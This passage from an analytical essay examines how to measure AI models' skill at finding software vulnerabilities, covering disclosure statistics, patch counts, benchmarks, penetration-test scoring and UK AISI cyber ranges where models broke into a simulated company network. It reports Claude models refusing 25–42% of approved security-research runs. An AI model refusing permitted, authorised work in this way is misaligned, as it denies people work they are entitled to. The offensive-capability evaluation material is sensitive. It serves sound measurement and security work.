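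The strongest reason for caution is that outsiders found many of the additional flaws. An average Glasswing firm published about 29 vulnerabilities per month before the launch and 116 after it. Its own staff found 28 of the roughly 87 additional vulnerabilities, outsiders found 36, and nobody knows who found the rest. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, although the outsiders in this count can include AI laboratories such as Anthropic. Outsiders' reports to Glasswing firms nearly doubled relative to their reports to Chinese firms. Better public models or greater interest in American software probably explain some of that increase, and may explain some of the rise in internal discoveries too.

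Mosk considers the rise in internal discoveries, from about four a month per firm to 32, the most direct evidence that access mattered. He also finds that researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in that code than researchers with no such history, and found more elsewhere. This is consistent with the firms finding their own flaws first, though part of the decline may have started before the launch.

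The study gives good reason to think that access to Mythos Preview helped these firms find more flaws, but much less reason to trust 120% as the size of that effect. The figure reflects the combined effect of a model, money, staff and other tools, so it doesn't show how much the model contributed and how much the harness did.

### Disclosure, discovery and attack

Mosk counts published vulnerabilities, and a company publishes one only after it has found, checked and usually fixed the flaw. Disclosures can rise without new discoveries if a company starts publishing flaws it already knew about. Mosk tested for this by measuring the time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it. The median fell from 75 days to 22 at Glasswing firms, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days didn't change relative to the Chinese firms. Neither result is what a release of old flaws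 would produce. The test isn't conclusive, because a company may reserve an identifier only when its fix is ready.

The number of flaws discovered can also far exceed the number disclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic claimed that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. The two figures cover different groups of organisations, but most of those flaws were clearly still unpublished. The finding that fixes didn't slow down is limited in the same way, because it covers only flaws that companies chose to disclose.

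The share of vulnerabilities exploited fell because the total grew, so it doesn't show that attacks fell. Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. Compared with the 26 large firms, that number didn't change significantly. Some of the fall in the share is close to automatic, because companies often learn of a flaw by detecting an attack, whereas the flaws a scanner finds are usually not in use by attackers.

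The data support the narrower conclusion that attackers made little use of the additional flaws in the first few months. Exploitation is rare, so the figures can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Mosk describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established".

### Selected successes and selected failures

Patrick Garrity and Bruce Schneier make a strong point about how little evidence outsiders can see. If a model produces 10,000 reports and 20 are brilliant, publishing only those 20 gives the same impression whether the other 9,980 are sound or worthless. Schneier and Lie call Anthropic's launch examples a "highlight reel" and write that nobody could tell whether they were representative. Garrity, writing for VulnCheck, was surprised by how little evidence came with the claim of thousands of serious flaws.

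Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, since maintainers had fixed hardly any of the flaws, and its hashes would let others check its claims later. But that didn't make the evidence it did publish any stronger. The outside firms have since answered part of the objection by finding that most of the reports they received were right about the code, but their reviews don't show how many searches produced no report.

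Neither critic denies that AI can find vulnerabilities. Schneier called the 271 Firefox bugs "an extraordinary number", and Garrity accepts that AI is an effective tool but says the story "goes well beyond any single frontier model's capabilities". The tests by Fort, Vidoc, and Galea Curmi and Wilde support that claim, at least for finding flaws.

The critics' low counts are selective in the same way. Garrity could link only one CVE record to Glasswing in April, but disclosure rules would have kept the number tiny that month whether Mythos Preview was highly capable or mediocre, so the count doesn't help decide between the two. The single curl vulnerability is more informative because the maintainers judged every report in that scan, but citing curl without Firefox is also selective.

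AISLE's own comparison has similar problems. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three FreeBSD CVE records each for Anthropic and AISLE in the same release cycle, and concludes that AISLE matched Anthropic on the software Anthropic had chosen to showcase. He notes that both companies may have findings they can't yet publish, and a single one would put either company ahead. The tally also leaves out how much each company spent and how hard the flaws were to find.

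## Measures that would support a capability claim

A measure supports a capability claim only if strong and weak models would get different results on it. Patches, tests with known answers, executable checks and simulated attacks on whole networks all separate strong models from weak ones better than a headline count of vulnerabilities does, though each leaves something out and a developer could inflate any of them.

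### 629 patches or 217

Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patched findings on 2 November 2026. A week later VulnCheck put the number of fixes at 217, which Garrity thought looked like "a staggering failure". He added that the number had risen by only 15 since early September.

Both figures come from Anthropic. The 629 is the dashboard's total of reported findings that maintainers have since fixed. The 217 is the number of entries in the dashboard's ledger with the status "fixed". Cornelißen treats the 217 as part of the 629, which leaves 412 findings that the dashboard counts as patched but the ledger does not label as fixed.

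Most of the 412 probably still have the label "disclosed", which means that Anthropic has reported them. Poireault gives 4,866 reported entries and 217 fixed ones, a total of 5,083. The dashboard shows 5,087 reports, which leaves only four that could be listed under any other label. There are two possible explanations, both guesses. Garrity suspects a bug in the ledger that inflates the number of disclosed findings, and the same bug could explain the low number of fixes. Anthropic may also not change the label until its usual 45-day wait after a fix is over.

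VulnCheck's own research also makes 217 look too low. Garrity has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a record when they release a fix. Some of those records come from outside the dashboard's programme, so they don't confirm the figure of 629, but it is the better estimate because Anthropic compiled it to answer this question.

The choice of denominator matters even more. VulnCheck divides its 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. But Anthropic had not sent about 87% of the candidates to any maintainer, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The dashboard's 629 patches are 12.4% of the reports maintainers had received.

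### What a patch measures

Patching takes a maintainer time, so a patch shows that somebody outside the AI company thought the finding worth fixing, but not that the finding was a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers had already dealt with at least 25 of the 36 reports that they judged to be ordinary bugs, and any fixes among those would count as patches too. Anthropic's pages also differ slightly on when a patch counts. The glossary requires only that a patch has "landed", while the dashboard refers to fixes that maintainers have released, and a release can come weeks after a patch lands.

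The number of patches also depends on how much time maintainers have. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* called it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws by the spring. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* suggests a reason, which is the huge amount of human work between the 23,019 findings and the 88 advisories in its diagram. A better model would add to the reports without giving maintainers more time to handle them.

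Fix rates can be misleading. KIberschutz, a small project that Cornelißen helps run, also uses AI to search open-source software. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12.4% for Anthropic. Anthropic leads in total fixes, by 629 to 96. Neither comparison shows which model is better. Cornelißen attributes his high rate to checking each finding before reporting it, which takes time and limits the number of reports.

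A developer who wanted a high fix rate could report only simple bugs, choose projects that respond quickly, or attach a finished patch to every report. Attaching patches would help maintainers, but it would make the fix rate a poor guide to how well the model finds flaws.

### Tests with known answers

A benchmark can measure capability without relying on maintainers. For each of 1,507 known flaws, CyberGym tests whether a model can write an input that triggers the flaw. It runs the input on the vulnerable and patched versions of the program. The input should crash only the vulnerable version, which is good evidence that it triggers the intended flaw and not some other bug.

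A benchmark score includes the failures, which a count of new discoveries leaves out. Mythos Preview scored 83%, so it failed on about 250 flaws, but nobody knows how many flaws it missed in the software Anthropic scanned. Every model also gets the same tasks, so scores are comparable if the harness and budget are the same.

A model that can reproduce a flaw somebody has described may not be able to find one without help. High scores also make it hard to tell good models apart. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own set of short challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so those challenges can't measure any further improvement. The two models scored 52% and 51% on challenges about avoiding detection, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement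 there.

Models may also have seen the answers in training. Developers can reduce this risk by using newly disclosed flaws, as OpenAI did with V8.

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. Older datasets often labelled code automatically, for example by treating every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, although a fix may also change harmless code. In 2024 Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a dataset with more careful labels and no duplicates, and tested models only on code newer than the training examples. One model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68% on an older dataset and 3% on PrimeVul. That model is now obsolete, but the result shows how much a flawed test can inflate a score. CyberGym is less prone to this problem because it runs the program instead of relying on a label.

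### Matching reports to known flaws

Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems, have to decide where to look for flaws rather than reproduce flaws from a list. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose a way to score AI agents on this more open task. Most of the researchers work at the security company Ethiack.

Experts first list the known flaws in a target, such as a website. The agent then searches the target freely and writes reports. A language model compares each report with the list and identifies every flaw the report might describe. Finally, an algorithm pairs as many reports with flaws as possible, using each report and each flaw at most once.

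Suppose a website has one flaw in its login page and another in its search page, and an agent submits three reports. The first is so vague that it could describe either flaw, and the other two both describe the login flaw. The algorithm pairs the vague report with the search flaw and one of the others with the login flaw, then treats the remaining report as a duplicate, so the agent gets credit for two flaws. Counting every report with a possible match would give it credit for three.

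This stops an agent from raising its score by repeating itself, but it rewards vague reports. If the first report was really about the login page, the agent gets credit for a flaw it never found. Conde and colleagues recommend rewriting list entries that keep matching several reports, which would help only when the entries themselves are vague.

The list will also be incomplete, because nobody knows every flaw in a realistic target. A report that matches nothing on the list may describe a real flaw the experts missed. Conde and colleagues therefore want experts to review unmatched reports periodically, add any real flaws to the list and rescore all the agents. Rescoring corrects precision better than recall, because flaws that neither the experts nor any agent has found stay off the list, and no agent loses points for missing them.

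The protocol also calls for several runs, since the same agent's results can vary widely from one run to the next. It scores the runs separately and as one campaign. An agent that finds the same five flaws in each of four runs has found five in total, while one that finds five new flaws each time has found 20, although their average scores are identical. Conde and colleagues also ask for the running time and cost of each run, and warn that a statistically insignificant difference after a few runs doesn't show that two agents are equally good.

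### Letting a program decide

A test can avoid disputes over the security boundary by defining it in advance. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with probes, small programs that each check one security property after an attack.

One example is Home Assistant, an app that can unlock someone's front door when their phone arrives home. Only the app should be able to report where the phone is. The probe records the phone's location on the server before the attack, reads it again afterwards, and reports a violation if it has changed. One of the AI agents found that Home Assistant accepted location messages from any app on the phone. Its attack set off the probe, although nobody had reported the flaw when the researchers wrote the probe. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-54318.

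The researchers wrote 495 probes for 13 Android apps. They tested five agents in two roles, as a malicious app on the victim's phone and as a remote attacker with an ordinary account on the app's server. The agents sometimes had the source code and sometimes only a scrambled version of the finished app. Each agent had two runs at each task, with two hours per run, and couldn't see the probes.

The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in a coding tool called OpenCode, broke a security property in 7 of the 13 apps when it acted as a malicious app and had no access to source code. As a remote attacker, it succeeded against the same 2 of 12 apps as every other agent. Access to source code raised the success rate across all agents and both roles only from 28.8% to 32.8%.

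The researchers counted vulnerabilities by attributing an attack to a flaw if the fix for that flaw stopped the attack, much as Klees and colleagues had done with crashes.

| What someone might count | Number |
|---|---|
| Successful runs | 124 |
| Different probes that detected a violation | 34 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 19 |

Three vulnerabilities accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. GPT-5.6 Sol found 14 of the 19 vulnerabilities, more than any other agent, and the weakest agent found six.

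Every successful attack broke rules specific to one app. General probes also checked whether an app had crashed, leaked a planted secret or changed a planted record. These probes ran only in the malicious-app tests, where they detected none of the 80 successful attacks. A benchmark that relied on such probes would have given every agent zero for those attacks.

The probes also have limits. They check only the rules that Zhang and colleagues thought to include, so an app may be insecure even if no probe detects a violation. The researchers chose the rules partly by watching trial runs by AI agents, which could favour attacks that such agents tend to attempt. The researchers are also not the apps' maintainers, who had confirmed 12 of the 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities the project found. Because the probes are public, developers could train future models on them.

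Refusals also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs and Opus 4.8 in 25.0%, even though the researchers had Anthropic's approval for security work. The available transcripts from the other agents contained no refusals. A low score for a Claude model may therefore reflect its refusals as well as its capability.

### Breaking into a whole network

An attacker who has found one flaw still has to reach something valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can do this using cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results on a much harder range.

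The Zero Energy range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models started on a computer connected to the network, with no password for it. They had to obtain a stored form of the administrator's password for the research systems, which would give them control of those systems.

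| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models received the goal and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

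This is far better evidence of offensive ability than a list of flaws. The models had to find a way in, exploit it and keep going until they reached the target, and AISI, which doesn't sell the models, judged the result. The test also separates the models clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes make it unlikely that its success rate on Zero Energy is below about 78%, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed on other networks.

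AISI reports several ways the test was easier than a real attack. It had turned off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. The computers lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also disabled some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets. That may have made the test easier, since the models were trying to obtain such a secret.

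The models also had more access at the start than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. AISI therefore tested only part of the attack it had planned.

The network was also small and ran entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. It had no real users, who might have been tricked, and none of the forgotten old systems that many companies have. A real network could be easier to attack in these respects. AISI adds that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the results.

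Irregular's September tests seem to conflict with this result. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two results are compatible if Irregular's targets had defences that Zero Energy lacked. A claim that a model can break into a hardened system should therefore come with a list of the defences that were on.

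Even a hard range may not stay useful for long. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range can still show whether other companies' models match the two Astras, but it can no longer show whether a newer model succeeds more often than they do.

### A minimum report for any count

These tests will not replace vulnerability counts, which are still the most direct evidence that a model finds real flaws in real software. A count would be much more useful if its publisher also reported the ten items in the table below. The table is a synthesis, not an existing standard, and its last column credits the work behind each item.

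| Item | What to state | Main source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Candidates, reviewed findings, reports, fixes or public records | Anthropic's dashboard |
| Unit | Crash, code location, root cause, fix or identifier | Klees and colleagues |
| Judge | Who accepted the findings, and on what grounds they rejected others | Google's work on static analysers |
| Severity source | Who rated the flaws, on what scale, with the CVSS vectors if there are any | FIRST and Anthropic's dashboard |
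| Sample reviewed | How many findings people checked, and how they chose them | Schneier and Lie |
| Exploitability rung | The furthest stage that anyone demonstrated | Lee and Brumley |
| Duplicates | How many repeats and known flaws the total includes | Conde and colleagues |
| Effort | Runs, money and staff time, including failed searches | Carlini and colleagues, Conde and colleagues |
| Baseline | What another model or method found in the same software for the same effort | Galea Curmi and Wilde |
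| Misses | Flaws in the same software that the model failed to report | Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner |

The next table fills in the list for two of the best-known totals.

| Item | Anthropic's 37,966 findings | Mozilla's 271 Firefox bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Candidates, before triage | Fixed in a release |
| Unit | Distinct crash or suspected flaw; test for "distinct" unpublished | Bug; rule for merging new findings unpublished |
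| Judge | Claude | Mozilla |
| Severity source | Claude; outside firms and maintainers for some | Mozilla: 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low |
| Sample reviewed | 6,376 (17%), not chosen at random | All, since Mozilla fixed each one |
| Exploitability rung | Total for each rung unpublished | Mozilla rated bugs without building exploits |
| Duplicates | Over 1,600 in the ledger; unpublished for the other candidates | Mozilla checked for known issues |
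| Effort | Total unpublished | Over 100 people wrote code; number of searches unpublished |
| Baseline | Unpublished | 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, with much less effort |
| Misses | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic's claim of more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, which had no breakdown by partner or stage, would leave more gaps than either column.

The first seven items establish what a publisher has counted. A claim about capability depends most on the last three, and both totals have the least information for those. Anthropic's dashboard also adds together candidates from Mythos Preview, other Mythos-class models and other Claude models, so even if all 37,966 findings were distinct, serious vulnerabilities, they would not measure the capability of any one model.

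The Firefox count is better evidence because Mozilla knows its own software and fixed every bug it counted. Most of the missing information would also be simple to supply. Mozilla could publish how many searches each model ran, and testing the model on an old version of Firefox with known flaws would give at least a rough idea of what it misses.

Missed flaws will always be the hardest item to report, because a publisher can't list flaws nobody has found. The publisher could instead report what share of a set of known flaws the model finds, or return to the same software six months later and count the flaws other people have found since. Later curl releases made such a count possible for the May scan.

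### Can a developer publish this much?

Schneier on Security objected in June that Anthropic refused to release details and "just says 'trust us'". Protecting unpatched software is a good reason to withhold a project's name or a bug's location, but not the ten items, which are totals and descriptions of method that don't reveal to an attacker where to look. A publisher would need to be careful only with small groups, because "three unpatched critical flaws" is harmless as a total for a thousand projects but not for one named project.

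The hashes on Anthropic's ledger are already a partial solution for individual findings. Anthropic records each finding in a fixed-format document, which includes the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings so far, and a separate hash of the proof of concept. It then runs the document through a standard hash function, SHA-3-512, and publishes the resulting 128-character string.

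Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the hash Anthropic published earlier. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different hash, so a match shows that Anthropic has not altered the details since it published the hash.

The hash also locks in the original severity rating. If an outside firm later revises the rating, Anthropic shows the new one beside the original. So outsiders can check whether Claude rated a flaw critical before or after the maintainers gave their view, provided the hash was public by then.

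A hash doesn't show that a flaw is real, because a document full of mistakes also produces a valid hash. Outsiders can judge whether the finding was sound only once they can read it. Anthropic's rules make failures harder to hide, since it never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and its date, not what was wrong. The number of hashes is also not a count of vulnerabilities, because editing a finding can give it a new hash and a new entry.

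The larger gap is that the ledger has 7,349 entries, while Anthropic counts 37,966 candidates. Anthropic decides which findings enter the ledger, so even if every entry were correct, outsiders would know little about the rest. Anthropic could close most of this gap without revealing any unpatched flaws by publishing a hash for every candidate as soon as a scan ends. An outsider, instead of Anthropic, could then draw the random sample needed for a better estimate of the true positive rate, and reviewers who had agreed to keep the details secret would examine it. They could check each document against its hash to make sure that Anthropic had not replaced a weak finding with a better one. The public would see only how many of the sampled findings were real, how many were repeats and how severe they were.
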